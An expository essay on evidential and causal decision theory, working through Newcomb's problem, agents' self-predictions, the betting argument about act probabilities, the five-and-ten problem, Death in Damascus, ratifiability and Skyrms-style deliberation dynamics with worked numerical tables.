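# Self-Knowledge of Future Choices in Comparisons of Evidential and Causal Decision Theory

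## Evidential and causal agents, and their beliefs about their own choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that is the best evidence of good outcomes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act she expects to cause the best outcomes, holding fixed everything outside her control. The two rules usually recommend the same act. For example, studying for an exam is evidence that a student will pass because studying helps her pass. The rules can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to cause it.

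Philosophers have often tried to settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory by asking which theory's followers would end up richer if they faced the same problem many times. The answer can depend on the agents' self-predictions. An agent's self-prediction is the probability she assigns to her performing an act now or later, and it is accurate when it matches how often she performs the act in such cases.

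### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. She knows all of this.

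| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of the agent's "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) and other later papers gave it a number for use in calculations. Here the number is 90%, and it applies to each act separately, so the predictor correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. An overall accuracy of 90% would not be enough. If nine people in ten two-box, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 90% of the time, but his forecasts do not distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers.

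The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or holds the million, so the agent can follow the advice without waiting for it. The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000.

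### Two ways of valuing an act

To state the two rules exactly one needs the notion of a circumstance, a full account of how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts, which she cannot influence. The philosopher David Lewis called this a "dependency hypothesis". Newcomb's problem has two circumstances, one for each column of the table. Let P stand for the agent's degrees of belief, and let u(A,K) be the utility of the outcome when she performs act A in circumstance K. Utility here is simply dollars. The evidential value V and the causal value U of an act are then

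V(A) = Σ P(K|A) u(A,K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A,K)

where both sums run over the circumstances. The causal formula comes from Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981). Evidentialists would not normally mention circumstances, since the notion is causal, but Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, notes that their own definition of V is equivalent to the one above.

The formulas differ only in the weights. V uses the probability of each circumstance on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and the 90% figure supplies those probabilities directly:

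V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an agent who follows EDT one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher expected value. With these payoffs, she would still one-box with a much worse predictor, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

### Where self-prediction enters

U uses the plain probability that the million is in the box, and the description of the problem does not include that number. It has only the probability given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing. To get from these to a plain probability, the agent has to weight them by how likely she thinks she is to perform each act:

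P(K) = Σ P(K|A) P(A)

Write q for her probability that she will one-box. Her probability for the million is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives

U(one-box) = $100,000 + $800,000q

U(two-box) = $101,000 + $800,000q

| Self-prediction of one-boxing (q) | Probability of the million | U(one-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
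| 99% | 89.2% | $892,000 | $893,000 |

(The table stops short of 0% and 100% because the usual definition of P(K|A) divides by P(A), and so gives no value for an act that the agent is certain she won't perform.)

Both causal values rise steeply as the agent becomes more confident that she will one-box. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each circumstance, so its causal value stays exactly $1,000 higher however the circumstances are weighted. A causal agent therefore two-boxes whatever she believes about her own choice, though that belief affects how much money she expects to get. In problems where neither act is better in every circumstance, a change in self-prediction can reverse the causal ranking.

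Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. When Chloe proposes to compute her causal values with the probabilities she will have once she has chosen, Erica points out that this gives the evidential values. As q approaches 100%, U(one-box) approaches the evidential value of one-boxing, $900,000, and as q approaches 0%, U(two-box) approaches the evidential value of two-boxing, $101,000. EDT in effect compares one-boxing at the bottom of the table with two-boxing at the top, while CDT compares the two acts within a single row. Much of the disagreement is over which comparison an agent should make.

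The evidential values do not depend on q as long as the conditional probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 while the agent thinks. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls such probabilities "rigid" and doubts that rigidity suits an agent who is learning about her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates. If she learns the motives on which the predictor based his forecast, her choice may give her little further evidence about the box. The two conditional probabilities then move closer together, which changes V(one-box) and V(two-box). If the probabilities stay rigid, however, EDT and CDT give opposite answers in Newcomb's problem at every self-prediction strictly between 0% and 100%.

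### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis recorded a taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Wells turns the taunt into an argument with two premises. The first is that people who follow EDT are richer on average in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT. The second is that the best explanation for this difference is that EDT gives rational advice in that problem and CDT gives irrational advice. The conclusion is that this explanation is true.

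A causalist will reject the premise that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return if that premise is used to defend one-boxing, because the "expected return" in that argument is V, as Wells observes. The argument from wealth at least begins from something both sides accept, that one-boxers end up richer on average. This follows from the description of the problem. Over a hundred rounds, a one-boxer can expect to find the million about ninety times and nothing about ten times, for an average of $900,000. A two-boxer can expect $1,000 about ninety times and $1,001,000 about ten times, for an average of $101,000.

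Causalists accept that one-boxers make more on average but dispute the explanation. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Wells makes the same reply with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer looks at the agent and fills the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and almost always makes $1 million. Green, who doesn't, two-boxes and almost always makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, even though she throws away $1,000 a month by one-boxing. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On his view, one-boxers are rich because they have this property, just as Blue is rich because she has blue eyes.

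The cases differ in what the agent knows about herself. Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about the box, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. The agent in Newcomb's problem does not know what the scan found. Her choice is her best evidence of what it found, so EDT still favours one-boxing. This difference doesn't rescue the argument from wealth, because Wells objects that the two groups had different opportunities, and they did. Lewis thought the matter was a standoff. According to the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, the standoff comes from a dispute over which cases belong in the average, which neither side can settle without begging the question.

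### What a long-run comparison assumes

In a long-run comparison, followers of each theory face the same problem repeatedly, and we compare their average returns. Gallow's Erica justifies using the long run by appealing to the law of large numbers. A two-boxer might get lucky in a single round, but as the number of rounds grows, the probability that her average return lies within any chosen margin of her expected return approaches 100%.

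An agent who faces the same problem repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds. Wells therefore stipulates that she always believes she is making a one-off decision, and that between rounds she forgets her past decisions and their outcomes. Otherwise, an agent who had two-boxed for fifty months would have excellent evidence about what she would do in the fifty-first, and her prediction of her own choice would change from round to round. She could also learn about the predictor's accuracy from her winnings. And if she thought that today's choice might affect next month's forecast, even a causal agent might have reason to one-box, because doing so could cause a later gain. The average would then mix results from several different decision problems.

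Erasing memories keeps each agent's situation the same from one round to the next, but it does not put the two agents in the same situation as each other. If both predict their own acts accurately, the evidential agent is nearly sure that she will one-box, so her probability for the million is close to 90%. The causal agent is nearly sure that she will two-box, so hers is close to 10%. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, makes the same point with a more reliable predictor, where the causal agent thinks her box is empty and the evidential agent thinks hers is full. Erica holds that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Read strictly, this condition rules out comparing her with Chloe. Erica could answer that they have the same conditional probabilities and that V requires no others, but Chloe has no reason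 to accept a standard of sameness built around V.

Self-predictions can also be mistaken. A causal agent who thinks she is 50% likely to one-box, but in fact always two-boxes, expects $501,000 a round and averages $101,000. The mistake loses her no money, because she would two-box whatever she predicted about her own choice, but in other problems a mistake of this kind does lose money.

### Present acts, later acts and the theory itself

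An agent can have true or false beliefs about her present act, her later acts, and the theory she follows. These beliefs affect a comparison of evidential and causal decision theory in different ways.

Her belief about her present act is the P(A) in the sum above. It affects causal values through P(K), but it does not affect evidential values if the conditional probabilities are rigid.

An agent's beliefs about her later acts enter both formulas through the utilities. The formulas assume that an act and a circumstance together settle the outcome, but they don't when another choice is still to come. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket to play Newcomb's problem tomorrow, the predictor has already forecast what she would do, and buying the ticket is no evidence about his forecast. The ticket is worth $900,000 to her if she is sure that she will one-box, and $101,000 if she is sure that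 she will two-box. These values are the same for evidential and causal agents, so EDT does not protect an agent from mistakes about her later choices. Wells calls an agent "reflective" when she follows her theory at each stage and believes at the first stage that she will follow it at the second.

An agent can also be unsure which decision theory she follows. Lewis argued that an agent who is still deliberating must be uncertain about her degrees of belief, her utilities, or the standard of rationality to which she will conform. He found uncertainty about the standard the most plausible in the case he was considering. If she does know her theory, she can often work out what she will do. But she can also predict an act correctly from a false belief about her theory. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, EDT and CDT agree that she should take both, since she can see what is in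 them. A causal agent who believes she is an evidential one will therefore correctly predict that she takes both. If one box is opaque the next day, she will predict that she takes only that box but then take both, and her earlier prediction will have given her no sign that she was wrong about her theory.

To compare the two theories, we therefore first fix the payoffs, the circumstances and the predictor's accuracy for each act, and then what each agent believes about her present act, her later acts and her theory. From these we work out what she does, starting with the last choice if there are several, and check her self-predictions against the result. Next we pick the reference population, which is the set of acts or agents to average over, and compute the returns. Finally, we ask whether the richer agents are richer because they chose better.

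## Deciding whether an agent may assign probabilities to her own choice

The causal values in Newcomb's problem depended on q, the agent's probability that she will one-box. Some philosophers deny that she can rationally have such a probability while she is still deciding. On their view, someone choosing between red and white wine may not assign any probability to choosing red. Isaac Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had defended a version of it in 1977. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes Spohn's remark that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to assume that someone has subjective probabilities for things under his control.

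The thesis allows other people to assign probabilities to the agent's choice, and allows her to do so before she starts deliberating and after she has decided. But it rules out her assigning any probabilities to her options while she deliberates, even ones that don't amount to a prediction. As Hájek points out, someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning isn't predicting which will win.

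If an agent can't assign probabilities to her own choice, she can't assign them to some other things either. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is her probability of one-boxing, so giving the million 30% commits her to giving one-boxing 25%. If she can't have a probability for one-boxing, she can't have one for the million, and neither act has a causal value. CDT can still recommend two-boxing, since it pays more whether or not the million is there. EDT can still recommend one-boxing if she has the conditional probabilities of the million given each act, 0.9 and 0.1, without having q. But she would have no prediction of her own choice that could be right or wrong, and CDT would give no recommendation in problems where the causal ranking depends on q. Whether to allow these probabilities also matters in practice, since Frank Arntzenius assumes in one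 much-discussed case that a bettor has no beliefs about which bet she will take.

### The argument from betting

Spohn's main argument starts from the usual way of measuring a degree of belief, which is by the odds at which someone will bet. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and should refuse the same bet at 80 cents. Spohn argues that this method fails when an agent is offered a bet on her own act. Because she can settle whether she performs the act, she only needs to consider whether the winnings make it worth performing, not how likely it is. Her willingness to bet therefore doesn't measure her confidence that she will perform it. If a degree of belief is just a readiness to bet at certain odds, it follows that she has no degree of belief about her own act.

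Suppose red wine is worth $12 to her and white is worth $10. Before she orders, someone offers her one of these bets on her having the white.

| Price of the bet | Prize if she has white | Probability at which the bet breaks even | Value of betting and having white | Does she bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $4.00 | 25% | $13 | Yes |
| $30.00 | $33.00 | 91% | $13 | Yes |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | 9% | $11 | No |
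| $10.00 | $11.00 | 91% | $11 | No |

Having red without a bet is worth $12, so she bets only when having white and betting is worth more than that. She takes the $30 bet, which should attract only someone at least 91% sure of white, but turns down the 10-cent bet, which should attract anyone more than 9% sure. No single probability of white explains both choices. She chooses this way because the $30 bet gains her $3, more than the $2 she gives up by not having red, while the 10-cent bet would gain her only $1. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, likewise says that willingness to bet on an option depends on the net gain and on how much the agent already likes the option, not on the odds.

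The problem remains when the stakes are small. If the prize is $1, she will pay up to $1 for a bet on red, because she is going to have red anyway, and nothing for a bet on white. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that fair betting rates therefore become 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that the argument works if one measures belief as Frank Ramsey did in 1926. Ramsey took a degree of belief to be a disposition to choose some gambles over others. A gamble on whether the agent will accept an offer only adds a sum of money to accepting or declining it, so her choices can't reveal a probability of accepting. Within Ramsey's framework, then, there is no such probability.

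### What the critics reject

Rabinowicz, Hájek and James Joyce all reject the premise that a probability is the same thing as a betting rate, so they can grant that bets on one's own present acts measure nothing. Hájek gives the counterexample of falling asleep. He is highly confident each night that he will, but he would be far less confident if a million dollars depended on it. The bet would make it harder for him to fall asleep, so it is a bad measure of how confident he is without it. Rabinowicz also concludes that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than one might think. Joyce wrote in 2002, in a passage quoted by Liu and Price, that the failure of bets shows that act probabilities are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

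In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent's q is fairly easy to measure. She can't affect whether the million is in the box, so she should pay up to her probability for the million for a bet that pays $1 if it is there. That is 10.8 cents if she gives one-boxing 1%, and 89.2 cents if she gives it 99%. We can therefore work out q from her price, although we couldn't from a bet on one-boxing. (An evidential agent would pay up to 90 cents whatever q was, because she would combine the bet with one-boxing.) A defender of the thesis has to reply that the causal agent has no probability for the million either. She would then have no fair price for a bet on a box that someone filled yesterday, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory about betting.

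Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts serve no purpose, since an agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is. This view fits standard decision theory in economics, where, as Huttegger explains, states of the world have probabilities and acts do not. It fits EDT and CDT less well. Hájek replies that the usual version of EDT divides by the probability of the act, P(A), to get its conditional probabilities, and that CDT needs P(A) whenever the agent thinks her acts are correlated with the circumstances.

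Joyce agrees that no one should reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", but he thinks an agent's beliefs about her own decision help to explain how she comes to act. As an option looks better to her, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and she has decided once she is certain. She needs no prior evidence for these beliefs because holding them helps to make them true. In his slides *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce adds that an agent should take account of what she is likely to do whenever it bears on what her acts would cause. In Newcomb's problem she can ignore what she is likely to do, since it never changes the causal ranking of her options.

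In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, whereas in Ramsey's scheme the belief comes only after the intention. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price trace this to transparency. If someone asks you whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your state of mind. Similarly, when the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether she will have toast this morning, she decides whether to have toast. If the owner then asks whether she expects to order toast today, she can only go back to the same decision. Her phone might predict her order from past purchases, but on Liu and Price's account that prediction isn't hers, because it doesn't involve taking responsibility for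 the order.

So Liu and Price don't reject the betting premise when it serves as a definition, but they do reject drawing a conclusion from it about every sense of "probability". On their view, deliberation crowds out predicting one's present act from evidence, as an observer would. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A decision, like a prediction, leaves the agent with a view of her future, but she bases that view on her reasons for acting. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), complains that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the thesis. Hájek does argue that the agent has better evidence than any onlooker, since she knows her own past choices and can feel which way she is leaning. Transparency is meant to explain why she still can't use that evidence as an onlooker would.

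This narrower thesis is compatible with q. Liu and Price allow an agent who has all but decided to two-box to give two-boxing a probability of 99% for that reason. Her prediction is accurate if agents in her state of mind go on to two-box 99% of the time, even if she didn't arrive at it by studying them. Comparing EDT and CDT requires her to have this probability, and the betting argument gives no good reason to deny it to her.

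### Acts that are still to come

Suppose the owner asks the guest whether she will order toast tomorrow. She isn't ordering yet, so she can answer by thinking about her habits and how hungry she usually is. Ramsey allowed questions like this about one's future conduct ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by "dissociating one's future self". Joyce, too, lets an agent ignore the evidence about her own acts only while she is deliberating about them.

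Hájek objects that the betting argument has no premise about deliberation, so it should apply to later acts as well. He is right about large bets. If the agent stands to gain $3 by having white wine tomorrow, she can expect to have it. But a bet of a few cents probably won't change her choice, and if she doesn't yet know which wine she will prefer, the price she would pay for the bet now reflects how likely she thinks each choice is.

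The thesis therefore threatens one-stage comparisons much more than two-stage ones. Take the earlier example of a ticket to play Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If s is the agent's probability today that she will one-box tomorrow, the ticket is worth

s × $900,000 + (1 − s) × $101,000 = $101,000 + $799,000s

At s = 50%, she should pay up to $500,500 for the ticket. If she in fact always two-boxes, the ticket brings her $101,000 on average, and the mistake can cost her almost $400,000. Levi and Spohn could accept this calculation, because she is deliberating about the ticket and not yet about the boxes.

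They would have to add that s disappears tomorrow, when the agent starts deliberating about the boxes. Hájek finds this odd, since she has learned nothing that would justify dropping a probability. Liu and Price compare her to a detective who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that the detective is still 75% sure. Whoever is right, the comparison is unaffected, because the agent buys or refuses the ticket before she starts deliberating about the boxes.

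What counts as a later act depends on what the agent can settle now. If the house rules let the guest order tomorrow's toast today, tomorrow's toast is part of today's decision, and the thesis applies to it. The same goes for a later choice that an agent can bind herself to now. The thesis can also apply to later acts that are correlated with the present one. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday and believing that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. Any probability he gives to next week's pizza is then also his probability for tonight's. In a two-stage problem that poses the same choice twice, a defender of the thesis would have to give up the later prediction too.

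### Certainty about one's own act

Perfect self-knowledge is also a difficulty for EDT in particular, at least on the usual formula for conditional probability, P(K and A) / P(A). If a reflective agent is certain of what she will do, every other act has probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0 for it. An evidential agent who is certain that she will one-box can calculate that V(one-box) is $900,000, but V(two-box) is undefined, so she can't conclude that one-boxing is better. A causal agent who is certain that she will two-box assigns probability 10% to the million being in the box, and both of her causal values are defined: $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

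Levi thought that if an agent could assign probabilities to her own options, any theory of choice would be pointless for her. As Hájek reconstructs the argument, a rational agent with such probabilities must be certain that she will choose rationally, and so certain that she won't take any option her theory forbids. Levi counts an option as available only if taking it is compatible with everything she is certain of. Her theory therefore permits every available option. Levi avoided this conclusion by denying that she can assign the probabilities.

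Hájek has three replies to the argument. A rational agent may have good reason to doubt that she will always be rational. Even if she has no such doubt, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then she can't exclude the others. He adds that being certain she won't order the white wine doesn't make her unable to order it. This last reply seems right to me about ordinary ability, but it doesn't help EDT with the 0/0. An evidential agent needs a value for the white wine, and being able to order it doesn't give her one.

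Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios of unconditional probabilities. Ramsey also thought that one could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. If conditional probabilities are basic, an evidential agent who is certain that she will one-box can still assign a 10% probability to the million being in the box on the supposition that she two-boxes.

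Some philosophers would object to her using that figure. In *The practical arrow*, Price quotes Ramsey's claim that, from an agent's own point of view, her present choice is irrelevant to any past event, though it can be a sign of the past to others. A woman's choice of doughnut may suggest to an observer that she grew up in Berlin, but it makes no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have grown up there. If the same held in Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice would give her no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT would agree with CDT. The standard description excludes this by setting the predictor's accuracy at 90% for each act. When a problem's description doesn't fix the conditional probabilities, an agent who is certain of her act can assign them badly.

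### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10. If the agent is a computer program that can reason about its own code and is certain that it will take the $5, the ratio formula leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined.

Ordinary logic can give a wrong answer about what would happen if the program chose differently, because it counts an "if ... then" statement as true whenever the first part is false. If the program takes the $5 instead of the $10, then "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if the program takes the $10, it gets a million".

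Such statements can even lead the program to take the $5. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the program searches for a proof of what it would get from each bill. If it finds a proof that it would get more from the $5, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The reasoning is as follows.

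1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
2. Both halves of S are then true, the second merely because the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
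5. So S does have a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, but the program goes wrong by treating S as information about what it would get by taking the $10 bill. Half of S is true only because the program doesn't take that bill. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the program never takes the $10. A causal agent who already knows that each bill is worth its face value, whichever she takes, doesn't make this mistake. But a program that has to work this out from its own code needs a way to reason about acts that it can prove it won't perform, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem.

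### Occasional random acts

One remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random. For example, in one round out of a hundred, a random device could make the program take the bill it didn't choose. Both acts then have positive probability, so both conditional probabilities are defined. The program also can't prove that it will leave the $10, so the false half of S is no longer vacuously true. If the program starts out preferring the $5, it will eventually take the $10 by accident and learn that it is worth $10.

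Under this remedy, the agent keeps making mistakes on purpose. Once the program has learned to prefer the $10, it still takes the $5 in one round out of a hundred and averages $9.95. That loss is small, but the same policy can be dangerous elsewhere. Hájek's imaginary restaurant also serves shots of petrol, and a diner who tried everything on the menu in this way would eventually drink one. The remedy also limits self-knowledge by design, because the agent can never be more than 99% sure of her act, although that self-prediction is accurate.

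In Newcomb's problem, random acts can give an evidential agent the wrong evidence. Suppose she plans to one-box, and the predictor can forecast her plan but not the device. The million is in the box 90% of the time whether or not the device interferes. Her accidental two-boxing therefore averages

0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

while her deliberate one-boxing averages $900,000. If she uses these averages as her evidential values, she will switch to two-boxing. The predictor will then forecast two-boxing, and her average will fall to about $101,000. Joyce makes the underlying point about a different problem: if a randomizing device is independent of the circumstance, using it doesn't change the circumstance's probability. She could ignore the accidental rounds because they aren't evidence about deliberate two-boxing. But if she is certain that she will never two-box deliberately,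 she is back to dividing by zero.

Joyce also notes that someone might penalize an agent for randomizing, and that an agent can often do something other than what the device indicates. If she is certain that she would overrule the device, she again assigns probability zero to the unwanted act.

It is simpler to leave the agent a little doubt about whether she will carry out her choice, as Hájek thinks a rational agent may. If she is 99% sure that she will one-box, and the problem still gives the million a probability of 0.9 if she one-boxes and 0.1 if she two-boxes, both options have evidential expected values. For her self-prediction to be accurate, she must slip and two-box in one round in a hundred, and for the 0.1 to be right, the predictor must foresee 90% of those slips. Her average is then $892,010, about $8,000 less than if she never slipped.

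## Working out a causal agent's choice when it depends on her self-prediction

A causal agent's self-prediction makes no difference to her choice in Newcomb's problem, and the same is true wherever one act is better in every circumstance. For any two acts A and B,

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(K) [u(A,K) − u(B,K)]

Her self-prediction can change only the weights P(K). If A is better than B in every circumstance, every bracket is positive, and no weights can make the sum negative.

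If A is better in some circumstances and B in others, the sign of the sum can depend on the weights. The weights depend on her self-prediction whenever her acts are evidence about the circumstances. She then can't tell which act is better until she has some view about which one she will perform. (A bettor is in this position if a reliable predictor tells her "you will lose", because what she learns about the game depends on which team she expects to back.)

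### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which adapts an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

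Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book whose entries are based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. The man dies if and only if he is in the city named in the book. He knows this and must decide whether to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right about 90% of the people who go to Aleppo and 90% of the people who stay.

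| | Aleppo in the book | Damascus in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Neither act is better in both columns. Write p for the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Aleppo is in the book is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, so

U(Aleppo) = 10(0.9 − 0.8p)

U(Damascus) = 10(0.1 + 0.8p)

| Self-prediction of going to Aleppo (p) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
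|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.92 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 8.92 |

Suppose he is 99% sure that he will stay. He then thinks that Damascus is probably in the book, so Aleppo looks much better and by CDT he should go. But if he notices that he is about to go, and becomes 99% sure of it, the two values swap and by CDT he should stay. Being confident that he will do either act gives him a reason to do the other. The acts look equally good only at p = 50%.

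A man who never revises his self-prediction decides quickly. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes someone who thinks there is only a 0.01% chance that he would suddenly travel to Aleppo. He concludes that Death is waiting in Damascus, so he flees to Aleppo. According to Arbital, his expected utility calculation is false. With the numbers used here, he would value the trip at almost 9, although only one in ten people who go to Aleppo survive.

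An evidential agent doesn't have this difficulty. Whichever city he chooses, he has a 10% chance of surviving, so V is 1 for both acts at every value of p, and any small advantage breaks the tie. If the journey lowers his utility by 1, V(Aleppo) falls to 0 and he stays. For a causal agent, the same loss makes U(Aleppo) 8 − 8p, which equals U(Damascus) at p = 7/16, or about 44%. He still prefers Damascus when he is confident of leaving and Aleppo when he is confident of staying. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) mentions this variant and another in which the book is more reliable about one city than the other.

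### Ratifiable acts

A ratifiable act is one that still looks best to the agent once she supposes she has decided on it. Richard Jeffrey introduced this test in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He used it to defend evidential decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, as Arntzenius (2008) notes in *No Regrets*.

The test separates deciding on an act from performing it. The agent supposes that she has decided on A, works out what she would then believe about the circumstances, and uses those beliefs to compare performing A with performing something else. Causal decision theorists compare the acts by their causal values. If U(B | A) is the causal value that B would have for someone who had decided on A, then A is ratifiable when U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

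In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the higher causal value whichever act the agent has decided on, so it is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. In Death in Damascus, neither act passes:

| | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on Aleppo | 1 | 9 |
| After deciding on Damascus | 9 | 1 |

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Arntzenius thinks it is a defect in CDT. He thinks that if someone can tell in advance that she will wish she had chosen differently, she isn't fully rational, a maxim he takes from the singer Edith Piaf. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) instead describes a version of Death in Damascus in which the rational choice is not ratifiable. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that rationality can't require an agent to choose a ratifiable option when she has none. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which city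 the man in Death in Damascus should choose.

### Deliberating in steps

So far the man has jumped from near-certainty about one city to near-certainty about the other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that an agent should change her self-prediction more gradually. When an act looks good, she becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform it, revises her beliefs about the circumstances to match, and recalculates the value of each act.

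Skyrms compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' causal values, weighted by how likely the agent currently thinks she is to perform each one. A rule for revising her self-prediction "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that look better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. Many rules do this. Under one simple rule, the man raises p by 10 percentage points for each unit by which Aleppo looks better than Damascus, and lowers it by the same amount for each unit by which it looks worse. If he starts at 20%, he gets these results:

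| Step | p | Probability that Aleppo is in the book | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 26% | 7.40 | 2.60 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 68% | 64.4% | 3.56 | 6.44 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 39.2% | 41.4% | 5.86 | 4.14 | 4.81 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 55.2% | 4.48 | 5.52 | 4.93 |

Aleppo looks better by 4.8 at the start, so p rises by 48 points to 68%. Damascus then looks better by 2.88, so p falls by 28.8 points to 39.2%. Each swing is 60% as large as the one before, and p settles at 50%. His deliberation is in equilibrium there, because neither act looks better than the status quo and the rule leaves p unchanged.

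The path p takes depends on the rule he uses to adjust it. If he moved by 5 points per unit, p would go from 20% to 44% to 48.8% and never pass 50%. If he moved by more than 12.5 points per unit, he would overshoot by more each time and never settle. Armendt notes that a man who adjusts continuously is sure to reach equilibrium in this problem, while one who adjusts in separate steps may need to shrink his adjustments as he goes.

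Arntzenius builds his "deliberational decision theory" on Skyrms's work. On this theory, a rational agent's probabilities for her own acts are in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. He shows that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and circumstances and the updating rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in her starting probabilities changes the result only slightly. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that such a rule leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. She isn't guaranteed to reach that set from where she starts, but this doesn't trouble Arntzenius, because he thinks an ideally rational agent would be in equilibrium all along. If there are several equilibria, he wants her to be in one with the highest utility.

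Joyce arrives at the same probabilities by a different argument. He requires an agent, before she chooses, to use all her available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations. If the man notices that he is leaning towards Aleppo, he has learned something about the book, and he loses nothing by taking it into account. Plommer reconstructs part of the argument as a point about consistency. Suppose the man believes that he always does what looks best to him. At p = 20%, Aleppo looks best, yet he gives himself only a 20% chance of going there. His beliefs conflict in this way at every value of p except 50%.

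Joyce accepts that a rational agent may perform an act she knows she will later regret, provided it has the highest causal value once she has used her evidence. His argument therefore doesn't depend on avoiding regret.

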